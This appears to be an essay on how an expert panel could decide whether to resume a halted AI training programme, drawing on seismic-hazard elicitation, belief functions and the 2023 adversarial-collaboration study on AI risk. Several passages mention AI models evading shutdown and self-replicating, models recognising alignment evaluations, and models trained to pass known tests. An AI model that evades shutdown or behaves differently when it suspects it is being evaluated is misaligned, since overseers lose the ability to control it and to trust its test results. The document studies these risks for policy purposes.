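The panel can make that weight visible. A minister torn between 0.01% and 5%, like a panel member in the same position, should approve only if the chance that 5% is right is below the break-even weight of 9.8%. So the panel can tell the government, "You should resume only if you are at least 90% sure that the concerned members are wrong." This advice is neutral in the dispute but offers no way to become 90% sure, and a minister would have to defend the answer in public.

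### How one expert changed the earthquake risk

Engineers who protect nuclear plants from earthquakes had the same problem in the 1980s. The US Geological Survey had warned that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Two teams then calculated, for each plant site east of the Rocky Mountains, the yearly probability that the ground would shake harder than a given amount. One team was at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the other was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body.

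According to a review by the US National Research Council, the two studies ranked the sites similarly, but Livermore's average probabilities were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The difference affected which plants might need expensive strengthening. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the medians differed much less than the averages. The National Research Council explains that when numbers span several orders of magnitude, the largest ones dominate their average. Livermore's estimates were more spread out, so its linear pool was much higher.

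Part of the spread came from Expert 5, one of several specialists Livermore had asked how quickly shaking weakens with distance. Expert 5's model combined Californian records, which linked the strength of shaking people reported to the motion instruments measured, with eastern records of how the reported strength faded with distance. The consultancy Risk Engineering objected that the Californian link might not hold in the east and that combining the two biased the results. It recommended deleting Expert 5 from the calculation (Department of Energy, *Seismic Hazard Position*, 1992).

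The Department of Energy, which had nuclear sites of its own, largely took that advice. Sites with results from both studies could use the two median curves, with Livermore's calculated without Expert 5. The department's working group also concluded that these sites should not use either study's average curves directly. A second consultancy had found that the gap between the averages came mainly from assumptions the experts had little confidence in.

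Livermore was already revising its study, and Expert 5 changed the model. At the Savannah River site in South Carolina, the preliminary new average was much lower, and the Department of Energy found that it was more consistent with the old results calculated without Expert 5. Other experts had also narrowed their ranges in the revision, so Expert 5's change can't explain the whole fall, and the new average supports the deletion less strongly than it seems to.

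The technical objections to Expert 5's model may well have been right, but the precedent is uncomfortable for an AI panel. Analysts looked at a result, found the expert who had pushed it up, and recalculated without that expert. A government that could do this after seeing the panel's estimates could approve almost any programme by finding fault with the most worried members.

The larger cause was the way the two teams had questioned their experts. Livermore's first investigation, in 1987, found that the studies had used different ground-motion models, counted earthquakes from different minimum sizes, and treated local soil differently. It didn't explain why competent people had chosen such different inputs. Later work at Livermore traced the differences to the questioning, and once the researchers allowed for this, the gap in the averages shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.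 Some of the gap between the AI camps could disappear in the same way, although four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly reduced it.

### Weighing arguments instead of averaging people

In 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The sponsors originally wanted it to reconcile the two studies. The committee instead wrote a procedure for future studies, because it had concluded that the worst pitfalls were in how analysts used experts, not in the earth science.

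Budnitz and colleagues separate roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A proponent argues for one model. An evaluator examines all the models and the evidence for each. An integrator estimates how the whole informed scientific community would divide its confidence among the models if everyone had the same information. Panel members first act as evaluators, giving their own estimates with ranges, and then as integrators. A member might say, "I think the risk is low, and I can defend that, but my estimate is below what most of my colleagues would say."

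A small team called the technical facilitator/integrator runs the discussions, produces the final distribution and has to defend it. If a panel member insists on a single model and won't consider the others, the team can remove that member under rules it published in advance.

The second role changes what the panel has to agree on. The committee distinguishes four kinds of consensus. Experts might all accept the same value or model, or the same probability distribution. They might agree only that a certain distribution fairly represents the panel's views, or those of the wider scientific community. The committee aims for the fourth kind, which it thinks may be the easiest to reach. In its test workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if limited to one, but they assigned very similar weights across the whole set of models.

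The committee still expects to use equal weights most of the time, but only if the experts are equally credible, depend on one another's data and models to the same degree, and are a fair sample of the field. Budnitz and colleagues recall a study in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale could strike throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that view 20% of the total. If only one specialist in a hundred would defend it, a weight of 1% would represent the field better.

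An AI panel could not use this rule to dismiss its concerned members. They make up 38% of the example panel, and in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least 38% put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Respondents may have been unusually worried, but even if the true share were a third of that, it would exceed the break-even weight of 9.8%. A SSHAC-style study of the example panel would therefore probably lead to refusal, unless the discussions persuaded people that the 5% model was wrong.

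The rule for outliers also has a bias that matters more for AI than for earthquakes. The committee advises against spending time on an unusually low estimate because it hardly changes the average. The arithmetic is correct, but as a result only experts with unusually high estimates risk having those estimates given less weight. An AI panel should ask for the same quality of evidence from the experts with the highest and lowest estimates, even when the evidence for a low estimate won't change the combined number.

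The integrator may sometimes drop numerical weights and judge the arguments directly. In an example from the report, two experts give different probability curves because one relies on evidence that the other considers irrelevant. The integrator decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant to the lowest values but can't be dismissed for moderate ones. The integrator then draws a new curve that follows one expert for some values and moves towards the other for others, shows it to both experts, and publishes the reasons with all three curves.

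The example panel's members might disagree in this way about a test in which operators quickly shut down a misbehaving model. The test is good evidence about models only slightly more capable than the one tested, but much weaker evidence about far more capable models. Averaging the members' overall estimates would lose that distinction. An integrator could use the distinction to estimate a low risk for the first stage of the programme and a higher one for later stages.

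This gives the integrator a lot of power. The integrator has to decide what the field would think, even though Budnitz and colleagues say the integrator isn't a "super-expert" with the final say on which model is best. In AI, both the developers and their critics would lobby to choose the integrator. Independent reviewers are the main safeguard. The committee wants them to follow a study from the start, because reviewers who arrive at the end can't correct a bad procedure.

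Later guidance kept the basic approach. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) drew on three workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers and regarded interaction between experts as the essential element. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* draws on applications in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain, Japan and the United States. A study should now capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", and the reviewers must confirm in writing that it does. This wording emphasizes whether a view is defensible more than how many people hold it, which suits a young field like AI safety, where a correct argument may have few supporters at first.

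The procedure has lasted, but that doesn't prove its estimates are accurate. A claim about shaking expected once in 10,000 years is hard to check. Seismologists can at least test parts of their models on smaller earthquakes, but there is no accepted equivalent for AI catastrophe.

### Belief and plausibility

A panel member who gives a probability of 5% may have good evidence for that figure or may know very little. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that AI risk is mostly a matter of ignorance and that experts should report that ignorance separately.

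In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The two blank sides leave four that could produce a star, so its plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might go by the three sides you had seen and say 1/3. In this theory, belief measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. The difference between the two is ignorance, here the three unseen sides.

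An expert's view of catastrophe then has three parts that add up to 100%: evidence for it (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. Lohn gets the probability from the first two, as C/(C + N). Two people can therefore hold the same belief in catastrophe and give very different probabilities. Here is how that could happen on the example panel:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
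|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical member | 0.005% | 49.995% | 50% | 0.01% | 50.005% |
| Concerned member | 0.005% | 0.095% | 99.9% | 5% | 99.905% |

These two members agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, but the sceptic thinks there is a lot of evidence that people will keep the models under control, and the concerned member thinks there is hardly any. They should stop arguing about how a catastrophe might happen and look at the evidence for safety.

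The formula is somewhat suspect, though. The concerned member's 5% is based on only a thousandth of the evidence needed for a full judgement, and the formula leaves out the rest. Someone with so little evidence might do better to start from a base rate.

Combining two experts' estimates is harder still. In one of Lohn's cases, one expert is 15% sure of catastrophe, the other is 20% sure, and each assigns the remainder to ignorance. The weight on both being ignorant is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. In every other combination, at least one expert provides evidence of catastrophe, so the combined belief is 32%. Neither has any evidence against catastrophe, so its plausibility is 100%.

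In another case, each expert assigns the remaining weight to evidence against catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 3/71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%. Across the two cases, the same two opening figures can produce a belief of 3%, 4.2% or 32%.

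Dempster's rule could badly mislead the example panel. If two concerned members each say 5% and assign no weight to ignorance, the rule gives 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.95²), or 0.28%. Each thinks the risk is ten times the tolerance, yet their combined figure is well below the tolerance. The rule treats each 5% as separate evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. That would make sense only if the two had independent evidence and had started from even odds, but AI researchers have mostly read the same papers. Lohn says that both rules are for independent assessments and admits that combination rules can give strange results.

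Belief and plausibility also don't show whether the risk exceeds the tolerance, because in the table both members' beliefs are far below 0.5% and both plausibilities are far above it. Almost any untested claim is highly plausible in this sense, including the claim that a long halt would lead to disaster. Lohn's practical advice, which is more useful than the combined numbers, is that a government should keep asking for a probability, and should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

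### Deciding with a range

If the panel reports only that the added risk is between 0.01% and 5%, the government can still decide by applying a rule to the two ends of that range. The most cautious is the worst-case rule (maximin), under which the government chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Resuming is worth −9 if the added risk is 5%, and continuing the halt is worth 0, so the government continues the halt.

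This rule is attractive when a mistake could kill a tenth of humanity and nobody trusts the probabilities, but it makes the verdict depend entirely on the most pessimistic credible model. If 20 members said 0.01% and one said 5%, the verdict would be the same as if all 21 had said 5%. Adding experts could make the worst case worse but never better. The panel would then argue about which models are credible enough to include, and one excluded expert could reverse the result, as Expert 5 nearly did for the earthquake studies.

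The worst-case rule is not always cautious. Suppose one member thinks a halt would drive training into secret laboratories, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 6% if the halt continues and 1% if training resumes. The worst result of the halt is now −0.06 × 199, or about −12, which is worse than the −9 for resuming. The rule would therefore lift the halt because of one member's estimates, against the advice of eight who think resuming is far too dangerous.

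A milder rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. If the worst result has weight a, resuming is worth (1 − a) × 0.98 − a × 9, which is positive only if a is below 9.8%. With equal weights it is about −4. The government can choose the weight in public, as it chose the tolerance, and doesn't have to claim to know how likely each model is.

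But 9.8% is also the break-even weight from the case against pooling, because with only one option at risk, Hurwicz's rule is a linear pool of the lowest and highest estimates. It ignores every estimate in between, including the four of 0.2%, and gives the same answer whether one member or 20 hold the highest estimate. A government that knows only the range may have no better rule, but one that has all 21 estimates and the reasons for them can use the break-even weight to ask what evidence would justify being 90% sure.

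## Adversarial collaboration

If a minister should approve resumption only when at least 90% sure that the concerned members are wrong, the minister needs to know what could make anyone that sure. Opponents can try to work this out together in an adversarial collaboration.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree start by restating each other's case until each side accepts the other's version as fair, which clears up disagreements that are really misunderstandings. Next they look for the point where their arguments diverge. Then they write down which findings would change each side's view, in which direction and by how much. A neutral moderator usually keeps the discussion civil and holds both sides to what they wrote. The written record matters because almost anyone can find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome result after seeing it.

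### A crux for the example panel

When the example panel split the risk into steps, a concerned member and a sceptic differed mainly about whether people could stop a dangerous model in time. Suppose the panel designs a test of that step. Engineers release a new model into a sealed copy of a large computer network and instruct it to spread, and a separate team has a week to shut down every copy. The result is a crux, a question with an answer fairly soon that would move someone's estimate of the larger risk. Before the test, the members write down these figures:

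| Members | Estimate now | Chance that the model survives the week | Estimate if it survives | Estimate if the team shuts it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| Four | 0.2% | 20% | 0.9% | 0.025% |
| Eight | 5% | 50% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Each member's two later estimates, weighted by how likely the member thinks each result is, must average out to the present one. A member who expects to be more worried after the test, whatever the result, should therefore already have a higher estimate. For the concerned members, 0.5 × 9.6% + 0.5 × 0.4% = 5%, which matches their present estimate.

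This rule limits the probability a sceptic can give to being persuaded by evidence. A member whose estimate is 0.01% can give at most a 2% chance (0.01/0.5) to any finding that would raise it to the tolerance of 0.5%. A concerned member doesn't face this limit and can, without contradiction, give a reassuring test result a 50% chance. So a sceptic who doubts that anything will change their mind may simply be applying the rule correctly.

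If the model survives the team's attempt to shut it down, all 21 members put the risk above the tolerance and the panel refuses. If the team succeeds, all 21 put the risk below the tolerance and the panel approves, even though the highest estimate is still 200 times the lowest. Real cruxes this strong have so far been very hard to find, although they are easy to invent.

### The 2023 project on AI risk

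Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament moved neither side. Some readers thought that the participants had not properly engaged with each other, or that the experts were the wrong ones. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this project, which recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

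The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

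The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 170.

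This small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which came just before the project. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned camp as a group.

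Misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock well. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its account of the opposing case closely matched what the opponents had written. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought many kinds of AI would seek power as a means to other ends. However, the organisers judged the match themselves and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them. A panel could use a stricter test by giving a position's supporters an unlabelled mix of statements from their own side and summaries by their opponents, and asking them to pick out their own side's statements.

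### What a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues measured how good a crux was by how much its answer would improve a person's forecast on average. For example, suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

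The researchers score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. When an answer moves an estimate from p to q, the expected gain in score is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Going from 25% to 6.2% gains 0.123, and going from 25% to 29.7% gains 0.0057. Weighted by their probabilities, the gains average 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.562 on the same scale, so the crux is worth about 5% of that. The median concerned participant's own best crux had roughly the same value. The sceptics' figure was 9.5%, which matches a crux that moves someone from 1% to either 3.37% or 0.41%.

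This measure suits a researcher better than a panel. The concerned participant's crux could cut the estimate by three-quarters, but it wouldn't change that person's vote, because the two possible results, 6.2% and 29.7%, are both far above a tolerance of 0.5%. The sceptic's crux moves the estimate by a few percentage points at most, but it could change the sceptic's vote, because 3.37% is above the tolerance and 0.41% is below it. A panel should therefore rank its cruxes by how likely they are to move members' estimates across the tolerance.

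The best shared crux in the project concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Out of 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, this was the best crux for 49. Here is the typical pair, under the aliases the researchers gave them:

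| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the testers find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. They will move closer only if the testers don't find the abilities and Yael becomes a little less worried. To calculate the expected gap, the researchers combined the two forecasts that the abilities will be found into a single probability of about 22%. The result is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly 5% less than now. The ratio between their estimates would also change only modestly if the abilities aren't found, with Yael's going from about 115 times Blake's to 99 times.

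Even the 5% depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. By Yael's figures, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as today. By Blake's, it is about 20.9. Blake expects some convergence because he thinks Yael overestimates the chance that the testers will find anything, so she will have to move toward his view. Both sides in a dispute like this can sincerely look forward to the evidence, because each expects it to support their own position.

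Some cruxes would push the camps further apart. One was whether three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. A concerned participant called Riley would go from 30% to 15% if they did and to 33.8% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire would stay at one in a billion either way. Each group's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Both groups probably assumed that only strong evidence would move these people, rather than planning to copy them. A panel should avoid using such questions as shared cruxes, since the camps don't trust the same judges.

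The sceptics generally wanted demonstrations, but even dramatic ones would have left their risk estimates far below the other camp's. One question described two AI-caused disasters within three years, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage. The median sceptic put the chance of this happening by 2030 at about 0.2% and, if it did happen, would have raised their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe to only 1.3%.

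### What the two groups agreed about

The groups disagreed less about AI itself than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But when asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, with three sceptics answering that it never would.

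At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

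The rows are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly. The concerned group put nearly all the danger in this century, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries. The sceptics argued that there would be time to learn, because a long tail of jobs would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

The concerned group doubted that there would be time. One of them said that sceptics list everything that has to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply the probabilities and get a small number, while the concerned do the same with everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will live safely beside something cleverer than themselves,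 and no test result due by 2030 bears directly on that disagreement.

Agreement about the year 3000 won't produce a verdict on a question that ends in 2050, but it does show that sceptics can give a low estimate for this century and still care about the risk. A sceptic who sees a 30% chance of serious harm in the long run has good reason to support research on controlling AI, and perhaps to vote for conditions on the training programme.

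The gap also depended on the event. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%, a factor of 32 apart, compared with a factor of 250 for existential catastrophe at the start of the project. The sceptics thought it far more plausible that AI would kill most people than that it would also kill the survivors in remote places. The groups might differ even less on the example panel's event, the death of a tenth of humanity.

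### Why the result may not carry over

The organisers chose participants because they held opposite views, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how divided AI researchers are. Nearly all the sceptics were generalists, while the concerned participants were mostly specialists, many of whom came recommended by the funder's staff or the effective altruism movement. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the disagreement was about AI and how much came from differences between two professional cultures. Two machine-learning researchers who disagree might find better cruxes, because they would at least trust the same kinds of evidence.

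Critics also questioned the definitions. A future in which AI permanently rules a few million surviving humans wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, so two people with similar fears could give very different answers. They also asked whether humans who defer to faithful AI advisers have been "displaced" as the main force in the world. The best shared crux has a similar problem. A model could avoid being shut down by renting computers from several cloud companies and restarting any copy that someone deletes, or by breaking into heavily guarded computing centres, which is much harder. If a model managed only the first, concerned members could declare the crux met and sceptics could call that a technicality. A panel has to settle such cases in writing beforehand.

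People may also be bad at predicting how events would change their estimates. After about ten minutes on the question about two growing disasters, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for existential catastrophe if the disasters happened. After about an hour, their median was 17%, lower than their estimate with no disasters at all. Some may have decided that the shock would force governments to act. They also often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because policymakers were paying attention. A panel should ask for these conditional estimates twice, some weeks apart, and treat large changes as a warning that the estimates may be unreliable.

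Cruxes that depend on tests of AI models are weaker when the models suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Most of the project's cruxes run until 2030, but one already appears to have come true. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. The crux officially comes true only if a panel of experts judges that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave the crux a 10% chance and the median sceptic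 20%. Both groups' forecasts of catastrophe hardly depended on it, because they saw that solving a maths problem is poor evidence about whether anyone will lose control of a model. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if the crux came true and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

The crux about the five alignment researchers is still unresolved. In 2026, two of them, Neel Nanda and Paul Christiano, were publicly warning of extinction or irreversible loss of control. Their warnings hardly suggest they have halved their estimates, but don't rule it out.

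Another crux is whether there will be an enforced international pause of at least six months. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% if there is one and about 22% if there isn't. A resumption panel would meet during a halt, so if that halt met these conditions, the crux would already be settled. The concerned members of a real panel might then be less worried than the surveys suggest, because governments would have shown that they can act together, but the panel would be deciding whether to end the pause that reassured them.

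A panel may find better cruxes in *Conditional Trees*. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on AI risk. A panel could start from such a list and add questions about the programme it has to judge.

### How opponents fare in other sciences

Researchers in psychology, economics and neuroscience have used adversarial collaboration for decades, though rarely. Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The complicated answers typically meant that each theory held under some conditions.

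No participant said that the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough, though these judgements can't all be fair. But 27 of the 29 participants would take part in an adversarial collaboration again, nine of them only in the right circumstances, and most thought the work was better than their other research. Serious quarrels were rare, partly because moderators paused heated meetings or negotiated with each side separately.

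The sample is biased in the method's favor because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock and Clark have also long promoted adversarial collaboration, and Tetlock worked on the 2023 AI project. Even among people who completed a project and chose to answer the survey, only about a third reported changing their minds, so a panel shouldn't count on its participants doing so.

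Political psychology offers a good example of a complicated result. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 Americans in total, that tested rival claims about who is slowest to change beliefs when the evidence changes: conservatives, people at both political extremes, or neither group in particular. The full title ends with "the answer depends on the question". Such a result improves a theory but would frustrate a panel that has to choose between resuming and refusing.

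The best-known recent attempt tested theories of consciousness. Supporters of two leading theories, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, agreed on a set of predictions on which the theories differed, and neutral laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people. The results, published in Nature in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither theory won, but supporters of both now have a public list of failed predictions to explain, which decades of separate experiments had not produced.

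A second consciousness project shows how to deal with rivals whose theories barely overlap. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran et al., 2025) describes a planned experiment using an illusion in which a moving pattern makes a stationary dot disappear from awareness. People will either move their eyes to where the dot was or keep their eyes still while the image moves to give the eye the same input. One theory holds that people become aware of something new only by actively sampling the world, such as by looking or directing their attention. It therefore strongly predicts that the dot will reappear sooner when people move their eyes. The two rival theories predict, less strongly, either the same difference or none.

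If the dot doesn't reappear sooner, that is evidence against the first theory, but an earlier reappearance would barely weaken the rival theories, because they make no strong prediction about it. The teams therefore run several experiments, each of which tests a different theory, and the leader of each theory registers a prediction and a level of confidence for every experiment. Robinson and colleagues ask readers to withhold judgement until all the results are in.

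An AI panel needs the same balance. In the exercise where a team tries to shut down a spreading model, the sceptics bear most of the risk of embarrassment, because they give the model only a 1% chance of surviving. The concerned members could be asked to make an equally confident prediction, for example that models trained in a certain way will develop hidden aims that outside testers can detect.

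The consciousness researchers chose their experiments in late 2020 and were still collecting data at the end of 2025. A panel can't take five years over each question, and it can't run the decisive experiment. Psychologists can observe the behaviour they disagree about, but an AI panel has to rely on indirect signs because everybody hopes to prevent the event in question.

### What a panel gains if nobody is persuaded

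Opponents can find that they disagree about the size of a risk but agree on what to do about it. In the 2023 project, one sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Another said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If a panel sorted its members by their estimates alone, it would place these sceptics in the camp assumed to favour going ahead. But if the panel's tolerance were 0.5%, a member who put the added risk at 1% would have to vote against resuming.

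Researchers who disagree about how AI will develop can still agree on policy. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon slips out of human control. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint text. They still disagreed about how soon AI would transform the world, but they agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments need to be able to track what AI companies are doing. A panel could turn points like these into conditions for any resumption, without waiting for its members to agree on the probability of catastrophe.

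The most useful product, though, is a written list of findings that would reopen the verdict. Suppose the example panel needs 14 votes and is stuck at 13 to 8, so the halt continues by default. The shutdown exercise would take a year and, as in the earlier example of waiting for safety research, lose 5% of the benefit. With the benefit of success at 1 and the loss from a catastrophe at 199, each group would value the options as follows:

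| Members | Resume now | Keep the halt | Run the exercise, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.01% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Four at 0.2% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Eight at 5% | −9 | 0 | 0.08 |

The last column for the concerned members averages two outcomes, each with a 50% chance. If the team shuts the model down, the members' estimate becomes 0.4%, and resuming is worth 0.996 × 0.95 − 0.004 × 199, or 0.15. If the model survives, they keep the halt, which is worth 0. The average is about 0.08.

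The nine sceptics would rather resume at once, but they don't have the votes, and they much prefer the exercise to an indefinite halt. The other 12 prefer the exercise to both alternatives. All 21 could therefore vote to run it, even though their estimates still differ by a factor of 500. This calculation relies on an unusually strong crux. If the concerned members' estimate would fall only from 5% to 4%, as the weak cruxes of 2023 suggest, no result would bring it below the tolerance, and the panel would spend a year on an exercise that couldn't change its verdict. The panel can check for this beforehand by asking members for these figures.

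The list should name who decides whether a condition has been met, because the people who wrote it will read it differently once they know the result. It should also commit the panel to stopping the programme and voting again if bad news follows an approval, such as outside testers finding a model that can evade shutdown after training resumes. A reassuring result should lead to a new vote rather than automatic resumption, because a developer that knows the exact test can train a model to pass it. In that vote, members who depart from their written estimates should have to explain why in public.
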